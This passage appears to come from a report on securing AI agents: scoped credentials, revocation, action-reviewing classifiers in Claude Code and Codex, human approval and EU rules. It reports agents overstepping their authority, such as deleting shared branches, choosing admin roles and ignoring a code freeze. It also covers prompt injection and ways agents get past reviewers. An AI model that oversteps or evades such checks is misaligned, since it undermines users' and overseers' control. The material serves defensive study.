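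A broker doesn't check whether a request is sensible, so an agent fooled by a malicious email can still get credentials for anything its grant allows. Users can also undo the protection by giving the agent a password. MCP's elicitation feature allows requests for more information from the user in the middle of a task. NIST notes that such a request could be for a password, and that MCP's rules warn against using the feature for sensitive information. If the user enters the password, the agent is again using the user's login.

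### Authority that can only shrink

An invoice agent might start a second agent to read the invoices while the first prepares the payments. The second agent needs permission to read invoices but not to make payments. If the first agent hands over its own token, the second can do both.

Token exchange can solve this, because the first agent can ask the server for a narrower token to pass on. Another approach is to let agents narrow a token themselves, in such a way that nobody further down the line can widen it again. A type of token called a macaroon does this with a chain of signatures:

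```
s0 = HMAC(secret key, token ID)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "invoices only")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "read only")
```

HMAC is a function that combines a key and a message into a short code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. The first agent holds `s1`. It adds the restriction "read only", calculates `s2`, and gives the second agent only `s2` and the list of restrictions. The second agent could add further restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove "read only" because it would need `s1`, which it can't recover from `s2`. The system that issued the token knows the secret key, so it can recalculate the chain and check whether the final code matches.

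Zhou and Zhang list several agent systems that limit delegation with signed credentials, including CAPMAS, which uses macaroons. They note that a language model may choose the initial scope. Cryptography stops later agents from widening that scope but can't correct one that was too wide from the start. A limit that several agents share, such as a common budget, requires a running total kept outside the credentials.

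Silverlock also applies the one-way rule within a single task. In his example, a finance agent collects a settlement report from a payment processor every night, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. Its grant also lets it open support cases with the processor. When the report arrives, the harness withholds it from the model until the agent has lost access to both the processor and the support desk.

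One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, but it no longer has the permission to open support cases that was part of its original grant. Only a newly authorised task could restore that permission. The final summary has a fixed format with no free text, which leaves little room to leak data through it.

FORGE, the rule system that tracks what an agent has read, would block the same kind of leak when the agent tries to send the data, while Silverlock's design removes the permission before the sensitive data reaches the model. He acknowledges that his design can't prevent a leak through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over. His paper describes an architecture but reports no trials of it. Cloudflare sells network and computing services that could host such controls.

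### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

Suppose a clerk notices at 14:02 that an agent is paying the wrong invoices and presses stop. The agent's process ends, but a payment token it obtained earlier is valid until 14:10, and a second agent or a queued job may still have it. Many systems check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it. Those systems would still accept the token, so any payment it covers could go out in the next eight minutes.

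Revoking the token without stopping the agent blocks new payments, provided the payment system is notified of the revocation. But a transfer that the bank accepted at 14:01 still goes through, and the agent continues working with whatever else it can access, such as files on its own machine.

OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate operations, and wants security staff to be able to do both. If an agent is compromised, they should prevent it from getting new credentials, end its tasks and sessions, and notify the systems it was using. They should then verify that the work it delegated has stopped. Microsoft gives similar advice and recommends rehearsing the shutdown, including how to reverse common mistakes such as unintended changes to records.

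Short expiry times limit the damage from a forgotten token, but delegation makes revocation harder. If two departments have each authorised the same reporting agent and one withdraws, cutting off the agent entirely would disrupt the other department's work. VERA, a system Zhou and Zhang describe, revokes the individual authorisation and lets the agent keep its access as long as an independent authorisation remains. Some effects outlast revocation. For instance, if the agent has saved a copy of a document, the copy remains after the agent loses access to the original.

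### What the standards cover so far

Token exchange became a standard in 2020 and DPoP in 2023, and companies can already use both for agents. Standards for combining them into a complete system for agents are much less advanced.

MCP's authorisation rules follow a draft of OAuth 2.1, the next version of OAuth. According to Silverlock, the July 2026 revision lets a server that agents reach over the web check their tokens before accepting a request. The revision doesn't define which tools a token covers or which values the agent may pass to them. A company that switches on MCP authorisation still has to enforce those limits in the harness or the server.

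Several proposals are before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, including OAuth. OpenAI's guide cites "AI Agent Authentication and Authorization", an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, is drafting another proposal called AAuth, which covers the identity of each running copy of an agent, permissions for tools, and audit records. NIST also points to Transaction Tokens, a proposal to carry the details of an authorisation through a chain of people and agents so that authority shrinks at each step.

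One basic question still open is whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants discussed this at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco. The distinction rarely mattered for a payroll program, but when an agent starts ten others and shuts them down a minute later, it determines whether someone reading the log can tell which one made a mistake. Microsoft recommends keeping one stable identity for each agent, with a named human owner, and putting time limits on its permissions instead of creating a new identity for every task.

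The US government is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) proposed in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that NIST build and document example systems using commercial products. They asked the public whether an agent's identity should last for one task or longer, and how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions aren't fully predictable. The proposal covers agents inside organisations but not unknown agents from outside, which are harder to control.

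It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference talk. That description still called the demonstration project "planned". The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, published by NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, lists the project's status as soliciting comments. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.) The centre has published a summary of the responses and now takes feedback continuously.

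In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised more general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how federal agencies and cloud providers can issue, check and revoke tokens securely. A company can apply that advice to its agents today, but the promised guide to complete agent systems doesn't exist yet.

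### Shared agents and valid credentials

All of this works best when one person gives one agent one task. Many companies put an agent in a shared channel, where it serves a whole team. In Silverlock's example, Alice is allowed to see revenue figures but Bob is not. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can open, and then Bob asks it a question. An answer based on that source would leak the figures. Limiting the agent to what both of them are allowed to see would protect the figures but make it less useful to Alice. Running a separate session for each person would lose the shared context that makes the agent useful to the team.

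Silverlock doesn't think anyone can yet build a complete solution. He cites CI-Work, a benchmark of simulated office tasks in which privacy violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%. He thinks the most promising approach is to label every item with the authority under which the agent obtained it, much as Fides does, and to compare the labels with the permissions of whoever is asking. The labels would have to survive summarising and caching, and the model can't be relied on to preserve them.

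Flanagan raises a different objection, about privacy. Detailed records of who delegated what can reveal a lot about the person behind an agent. An airline needs to know that an agent may book a flight, but not that the traveller has a medical condition and is secretly going to a job interview. If several services can link an agent's activities to the same user, they may be able to infer these details. She argues that a service can often verify an agent's authority without learning whose agent it is.

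Several readers of NIST's August post objected that identity is the easier half of the problem. One pointed out that an agent can switch tools or hand work to another agent after being authorised, so the work can drift from what the user wanted even when every identity and permission is valid. Another wrote that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. Both problems have little room to arise when a token covers a single invoice, but a lot when it covers answering customers' emails, because an agent with valid credentials can write to the right customer and still promise a refund that the company never offers.

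## The case for a second model that reviews each action

A coding agent uses the command `git push` to upload its work to a repository, the shared store where a team keeps its code. The upload is usually routine if the repository is private, but the same command can leak confidential code if the repository is public. The agent may have valid credentials for both kinds of repository, and blocking `git push` altogether would stop its ordinary work.

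A company could list the repositories it approves, but some code belongs in the public repository. The right decision also depends on what the files contain and what the user asked for. Supporters of action classifiers want a second model to weigh these factors before each risky action. The classifier reads the proposed action and some of the conversation that led to it, then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person.

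Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a classifier of this kind in its auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that the classifier blocked inside the company. In one, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. After each block, Claude either found a safer way or checked with the user.

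The billing case is the best example of why a second model is useful. A company could forbid agents to assign administrator roles, but then an agent couldn't assign one to someone who needed it. The classifier could instead compare the role with the request. Anthropic picked these examples, though, so they don't show how often the classifier succeeds.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A classifier with that instruction might have caught the invoice agent renewing the document-signing subscription, but Anthropic's published tests cover coding, not payments.

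Developers also write many rules that a product's fixed controls can't enforce. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and found that only about 4–16% of the security rules retrieved from them matched a built-in control. For example, a permission rule can block the command `rails credentials`, but no built-in control matches "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the built-in controls don't inspect the contents of a code change. A company could add a secret scanner to enforce that rule, so the figure understates what fixed rules can do with some extra programming.

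### How auto mode handles one command

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

A developer at Anthropic asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and Claude responded with a command to delete them from the shared server. Auto mode should now block this kind of action.

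The harness first compares the command with the permission rules the developer or company has set. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule usually lets it run without further review. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as a rule for every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, stay in force.

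If no rule covers an action, the harness approves most file reads and ordinary edits inside the project folder. Anthropic reasons that developers can review those edits later through version control. Changes to a few protected files, including Claude Code's own settings, still need review.

The branch deletion fits none of these exemptions, so it goes to the classifier. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the command, it reviews the same material again, reasoning through it before deciding.

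The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and Claude's tool calls other than simple lookups. The harness withholds Claude's explanations so that Claude can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also withholds the results of tool calls, where most injected instructions arrive. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, in which an agent exceeds what the user authorised while trying to help. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

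Withholding results from the classifier makes some actions harder to judge. If Claude tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the name or invented it.

A separate check screens tool results before Claude reads them. If a web page seems to contain injected instructions, Claude still receives the page, but with a warning. To succeed, an attack therefore has to mislead Claude despite any warning, and the resulting action has to be approved by a classifier that never receives the page.

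The classifier's rules are in plain English, and Anthropic gives them an order of precedence. Hard denials come first, and no user request can override them. They cover data exfiltration, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own hard denials.

Soft denials come next, and a listed exception or a specific request can override them. "Clean up old branches" doesn't specifically authorise deleting anything from the shared server, so the classifier should block the command and return a reason. Claude might then delete only the local copies, or ask the developer. If the developer tells Claude to delete a particular branch from the server, the classifier can allow that deletion.

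The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", so it might have enforced the freeze that Replit's agent ignored. But it finds these limits by rereading the conversation at each check, and a limit may be lost when Claude Code condenses older messages in a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand. If Claude Code is running unattended and there is nobody to ask, the blocked action still doesn't run, but Claude carries on working.

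For a `git push`, Claude Code now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. If it can't determine this, the classifier doesn't block the upload for that reason alone, so even the case best suited to a classifier depends on good information. Administrators can provide some of that information by describing the company's trusted repositories, storage and internal websites in plain language.

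### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally runs in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Actions that the sandbox permits run without review, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. To do more, such as editing a file outside the permitted folders or contacting a blocked website, Codex has to request approval. The Auto-review feature sends that request to a second Codex agent instead of a person. The reviewer decides on that one action and can't widen the sandbox for later ones.

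*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) argues for a separate reviewer because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval check as one more obstacle. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

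The two products give their reviewers different information:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions not settled by a permission rule, except reads and edits in the project folder | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and tool calls that need approval |
| The agent's messages to the user | Withheld | Included |
| Results of tool calls | Withheld | Relevant ones included |
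| After repeated blocks | Asks the user to approve actions after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

OpenAI's reviewer can use the results to check where a file or job name came from, but those results can also expose it to injected instructions. Neither reviewer receives the main agent's hidden reasoning. In Codex, a user can override a denial for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry as well and may refuse again.

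### How many dangerous actions get through

Anthropic tested its classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, to measure how often the classifier interrupts normal work. The second contained 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

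| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes most of the needless interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history.

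Anthropic designed and ran this test itself, on its own employees' sessions. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so a 17% miss rate is about nine misses, and the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model. It says auto mode is a big improvement for people who would otherwise run Claude with no checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who carefully approves every action.

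For the next test, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo retested it on a separate set that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

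Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both sets. Part of that improvement therefore comes from attacks the company had already studied, although the results on the separate set suggest that much of it is real. These figures don't measure the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The company prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even without auto mode's safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test shows very little about what auto mode adds.

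The results for Codex are more informative on that point. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The Auto-review setup also restores the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole reduction. The test also predates a new version of Auto-review, which OpenAI released soon afterward.

The testers also hadn't adapted the attacks to auto mode, since they had tuned them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem. Willison (2026) noted in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode less than three weeks after the announcement. The attack worked in three or four of every five runs, according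 to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, though Rehberger cautioned that the samples were small.

OpenAI's own tests of Auto-review had similar results. Trębacz and colleagues found that it denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. It denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when the tests included other categories, such as destructive deletions. The researchers considered many of the additional misses too minor to block.

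*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a much harsher independent test, gave Claude Code 128 tasks with deliberately ambiguous limits, such as cancelling "my stale job" when other people's jobs had similar names. Auto mode allowed 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because some never reached the classifier. When the usual command for cancelling jobs or deleting files was missing, Claude often edited the file that listed them instead, and edits inside the project folder skip review.

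Even among the actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked nearly a third of the safe ones. The researchers warn against comparing the 70.3% with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose tasks where authorised and unauthorised targets were easy to confuse. They ran the test in spring 2026, before the changes that followed Apollo's exercise. But real requests are often vague too, and fixed rules leave a classifier to interpret them.

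### Repeated chances and shared weaknesses

The main objection is that a classifier will always miss some actions it should block, and the misses add up when an agent works all day. If the miss rate for overeager actions is 17% and each miss is independent, the chance that at least one of ten such actions gets through is about 84%. Attackers can also keep trying. Stopping the agent after repeated blocks limits the attempts within a session, but it doesn't help when the classifier allows an action the first time.

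A second model may also fail in the same situations as the first. If an injected instruction misleads the agent once in 100 attempts, the reviewer misses one in ten of the resulting actions, and the two failures are unrelated, one attempt in 1,000 should succeed. But in both products the reviewer comes from the same company as the agent and probably has much of the same training, so a request that misleads one may well mislead the other.

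Withholding tool results from Anthropic's classifier removes one cause of failure that it would otherwise share with Claude. But both still read the project's instruction file, so a hostile instruction there would reach both. OpenAI's testers sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed.

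Some misses happen because the reviewer lacks information. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, a command that normally deletes temporary files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and in one of the paper's examples it deletes the source code and its history. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell what it will delete.

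One test of Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, used tasks where an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the tasks with no review and in 62.7% with auto mode. The agent and the classifier were both models from other companies, so the result reflects auto mode's design more than Anthropic's own models.

Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated container without network access. It gives the reviewing model a list of the effects and undoes the command if the reviewer objects. When they used Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, the rate of harm fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2% of the harmless versions. This makes a good case for showing reviewers what a command does. Caper wouldn't help as much with payments or emails, because restoring a container doesn't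 reverse them.

### Combining the classifier with enforced limits

Both companies accept the main objection and advise customers not to rely on the classifier alone. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The classifier is a second check after the permission rules, and deny rules apply in every mode. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also recommends running auto mode in an isolated environment, although the product doesn't require one.

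OpenAI describes Auto-review as a complement to good sandbox design and monitoring. If the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox first, for example by adding a folder that the agent legitimately needs. It warns against broad exceptions, such as allowing every command that begins with `python`, because they can remove the boundary the reviewer is meant to guard.

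With this arrangement, the classifier's misses matter less. If the sandbox can't reach the production database and the agent has no credentials for it, the agent can't delete customer records even if the classifier wrongly approves the attempt. The classifier then handles actions that the company can't simply forbid, such as uploads to a repository that the agent uses every day.

Some of Anthropic's customers already work this way, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on the company's blog. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use fixed rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. Before auto mode reviews anything, Gusto, a business-software company, sends its agents' MCP traffic through a proxy that restricts which tools they can use. When one of its cloud engineers works on live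 infrastructure, he turns auto mode off and checks each tool call himself.

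## The case for human approval of consequential actions

When Gusto's engineer turns off auto mode to work on live infrastructure, every tool call waits for his decision. Supporters of human approval want companies to build that pause into any agent that can move money, delete records or contact customers, so that the pause doesn't depend on one careful employee. The agent prepares the action, and the harness or the affected system holds it until a person with the right authority approves it.

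### Why a person should decide

The first reason to require human approval is responsibility. If an agent accepts a bad contract, the company may have to honour it, and it can't discipline or sue the agent. The company therefore has good reason to want one of its own people to make the commitment.

Responsibility also becomes harder to trace as agents share work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes a group of agents that approve payments together. One plans, another retrieves data and another acts. Each agent makes only part of the decision and the logs are scattered, so when a payment goes wrong, investigators struggle to find the cause. An approval step gives them one point at which a particular person saw the proposed payment and agreed to it. The guidance tells companies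 to define in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) takes a similar position in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. One of the framework's case studies is a system at the consulting firm PwC that drafts sections of internal reports. Specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it, and a separate "use case owner" is accountable for making sure these checks exist. The second role matters because a specialist who has no time to read the drafts can't fairly be blamed alone for approving a bad one.

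Human approval is most valuable for actions that nobody can reverse. If an agent makes a bad edit to a file, a developer can review it the next morning and restore the old version. But if an agent emails a customer someone else's medical details, a log can help the company respond to the mistake but can't undo the disclosure.

A person may also know something that no system records. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that handles expenses and notices that the company is overspending on software subscriptions. The company would probably want someone to approve any cancellations. The finance director might have promised to keep a subscription for an audit, even though nobody has opened it for months, and never written the promise down.

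There is some evidence that people often have this kind of knowledge. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. These were coding sessions in which someone was already watching, so the figure doesn't show how often an approver in a finance department would catch a mistake.

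### What an agent can complete before anyone decides

Before choosing where to require approval, a company needs to know what the agent could do without it. OpenAI offers two measures. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. A person or a policy engine could make that decision, but the agent itself could not.

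OpenAI applies these ideas to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. The task sounds modest, but the agent may be able to read sensitive records and prepare messages to people outside the company, so its reachable surface is broad. The table compares three ways a company might set it up:

| Setup | Worst outcome before another decision |
|---|---|
| Reads all cases and sends replies itself | Emails many customers' records to a stranger |
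| Reads all cases, but an employee approves each reply | Leaks records by another route, such as the text of a web search |
| Reads only the assigned case, has no other route out, and an employee approves each reply | Writes a bad draft, which the employee can reject |

An agent that needs approval to send email, but not to read records or search the web, can still leak data by including what it has read in a search query. This risk is easy to overlook. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting both the data an agent can read and the ways it can affect the outside world. Approval works best as a final check after these limits are in place.

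Limits on what an agent can do without approval have to account for repeated actions. If a company requires approval only for individual payments above €500, a faulty agent could make 100 payments of €499 and spend €49,900 without anyone's approval. The company also needs a limit on the total.

### Choosing the actions

IMDA suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision, and for irreversible ones, such as permanent deletion, payments and outgoing messages. It also suggests requiring approval when an agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database outside its normal work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can also set their own thresholds, such as an amount above which purchases need approval.

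A company needs more than one of these tests. For example, when an accounts agent changes a supplier's bank account number, the change is easy to reverse, so a rule about irreversible actions would miss it. But the change is high-stakes because the next payment will go to the new account. Opening an old payroll file changes nothing, and only a test for unusual behaviour would catch it. Paying an invoice is irreversible, but if a manager has already approved it, asking her again would waste her time.

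The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners are more cautious, recommending agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, with human controls to stop an agent from moving on to anything riskier. For high-stakes actions, they recommend requiring agreement from several agents and then approval from a person. A company that strictly limited its agents to low-risk tasks would rarely need these checks.

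Selective approval is practical only if the selected actions are a small share of the total. In a study of agent use, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that its customers' agents had made through its public API, and used Claude to classify each one from its context. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval.

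At that rate, an agent that made 500 tool calls in a day would produce about four approval requests if only irreversible actions needed approval. A reviewer could give four requests proper attention, which would be impossible with 500.

The average may not apply to a particular agent, though. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may read and edit dozens of files before doing anything permanent. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls, agents that make many small calls count for more in the average. An agent that answers customers may send an irreversible message in every task, so its approver could face hundreds of requests a day.

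Claude's classifications are also uncertain. It couldn't distinguish real actions from tests, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share with a person involved is probably below 73%. Anthropic also couldn't link calls into complete tasks, and a series of reversible steps can together have serious consequences. The study suggests that selective approval could work for coding agents, but it doesn't settle whether it would for most other work.

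### What to ask, and how often

In the simplest design, the user approves or rejects one action at a time. In Claude's apps, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Anthropic gives the example of a user who always lets Claude read her calendar but wants to approve each invitation before it goes out. This works well for tasks with a few actions, but when a task involves dozens, people start to pay less attention to the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue.

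An agent can ask for approval less often if it reuses earlier answers. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, an IMDA case study, how long an approval lasts depends on the action. Reading a file needs no approval. Permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. Tools connected through MCP follow allow, ask and deny rules, and a newly connected server needs a separate trust check.

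A permanent approval is risky because a similar command can later do something different. A developer might approve a command that downloads a page of documentation, and the agent might later append an instruction that writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can ask again even if the developer has approved the pattern, but only if it detects that the new command is suspicious.

Users can also approve a whole plan at once. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, Claude presents the steps it intends to take, and the user can edit them before Claude carries them out. This fits how people already divide the work. In a separate analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

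Approving a plan in advance is a weaker safeguard when the agent learns something important while carrying it out. A person who approves a plan to file travel receipts hasn't considered what the agent should do if the expense system rejects the hotel bill. Unless the harness enforces the approved plan, it is only a written policy. A company could let the agent carry out the routine steps of an approved plan and still require a separate decision before it sends or pays anything.

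Whatever the design, the approver has to understand the request. "Allow the agent to use email?" is hardly a question anyone can answer well. OpenAI advises showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. For the agent that drafts customer replies, a request might contain:

```
Action:      Send email
To:          claims@partner.example (outside the company)
Attachment:  Full history of case 4471 (customer data)
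Requested:   By support agent, for J. Ortiz
Reversible:  No
```

When an agent asks to send an email, the approval request should show the recipient and any attachment, so that an approver who expected a short reply to a customer would immediately notice a difference. The harness should take these details from the agent's actual call to send the email, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also describe the email wrongly. The approval should cover only that email, with that attachment.

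Plain language helps approvers understand technical actions. CodeBuddy adds an explanation to complicated commands. In Tencent's example, a dense line of code that creates a compressed backup of a database comes with an explanation that the original data won't change. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, without long logs. It also suggests that approvers justify high-risk decisions in writing, and that the system deny an action by default if it can't reach anyone. An urgent email may then wait until Monday, but without this default the agent could act unapproved whenever the approver is away.

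Agents can also ask for help without being required to. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex coding tasks as on the simplest ones. In 11% of the cases where Claude stopped itself, it did so to request approval or confirmation before acting. These questions are useful because they can cover situations that no administrator foresaw, but the model still decides when to ask them.

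### What current systems offer

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems, most of them from academic research, that let individual users influence an agent's permissions. In May and June 2026, they also tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They granted access to an email account or a folder, tried each setting, and then revoked the access.

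The research systems are mostly designed to avoid interrupting the user. Only three rely on the user to decide during the task whether an action is acceptable. Two of those, IsolateGPT and GAAP, store the answer and apply it to later requests, while Prudentia prompts the user each time. Users also need to be able to change or revoke a permission later, but only six of the 21 systems clearly allow this, and two of those six allow it only between sessions.

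The commercial products asked for approval much more often, and four of the five did so at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for the browser and opened Gmail without asking.

The most worrying result was that Claude sometimes created an email draft without requesting approval, even with its "Needs approval" setting on. A technical log recorded that the action needed no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A draft does little harm by itself, but if the setting sometimes leaves it to the model whether to request approval, users can't be sure which actions they will get to review.

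Revoking access was also unreliable. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, new sessions started without the old permissions, but a reopened session kept its access to a folder. The researchers found no way to remove that access within the app.

Researchers who examined commercial agents and 21 research systems conclude that the commercial agents tend to make users choose between constant requests for approval and an automatic reviewer they can barely control. These products change quickly and their code isn't public, so some of these faults may already be gone. None of the research systems fully combines little effort for users, formally precise rules and predictable enforcement, though the researchers think a system could.

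### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists high-risk fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The class also includes AI built into certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that pays a company's invoices probably wouldn't.

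According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. Oversight measures should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

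Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. Its strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum when the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

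These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are:

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed fields, such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

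A system on the market before the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It prefers rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act takes much the same approach.

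The Article also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. A provider can warn recruiters not to trust an agent's ranking too readily, but the employer decides how many candidates each recruiter must review each day.

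## Does anyone know what an agent can reach?

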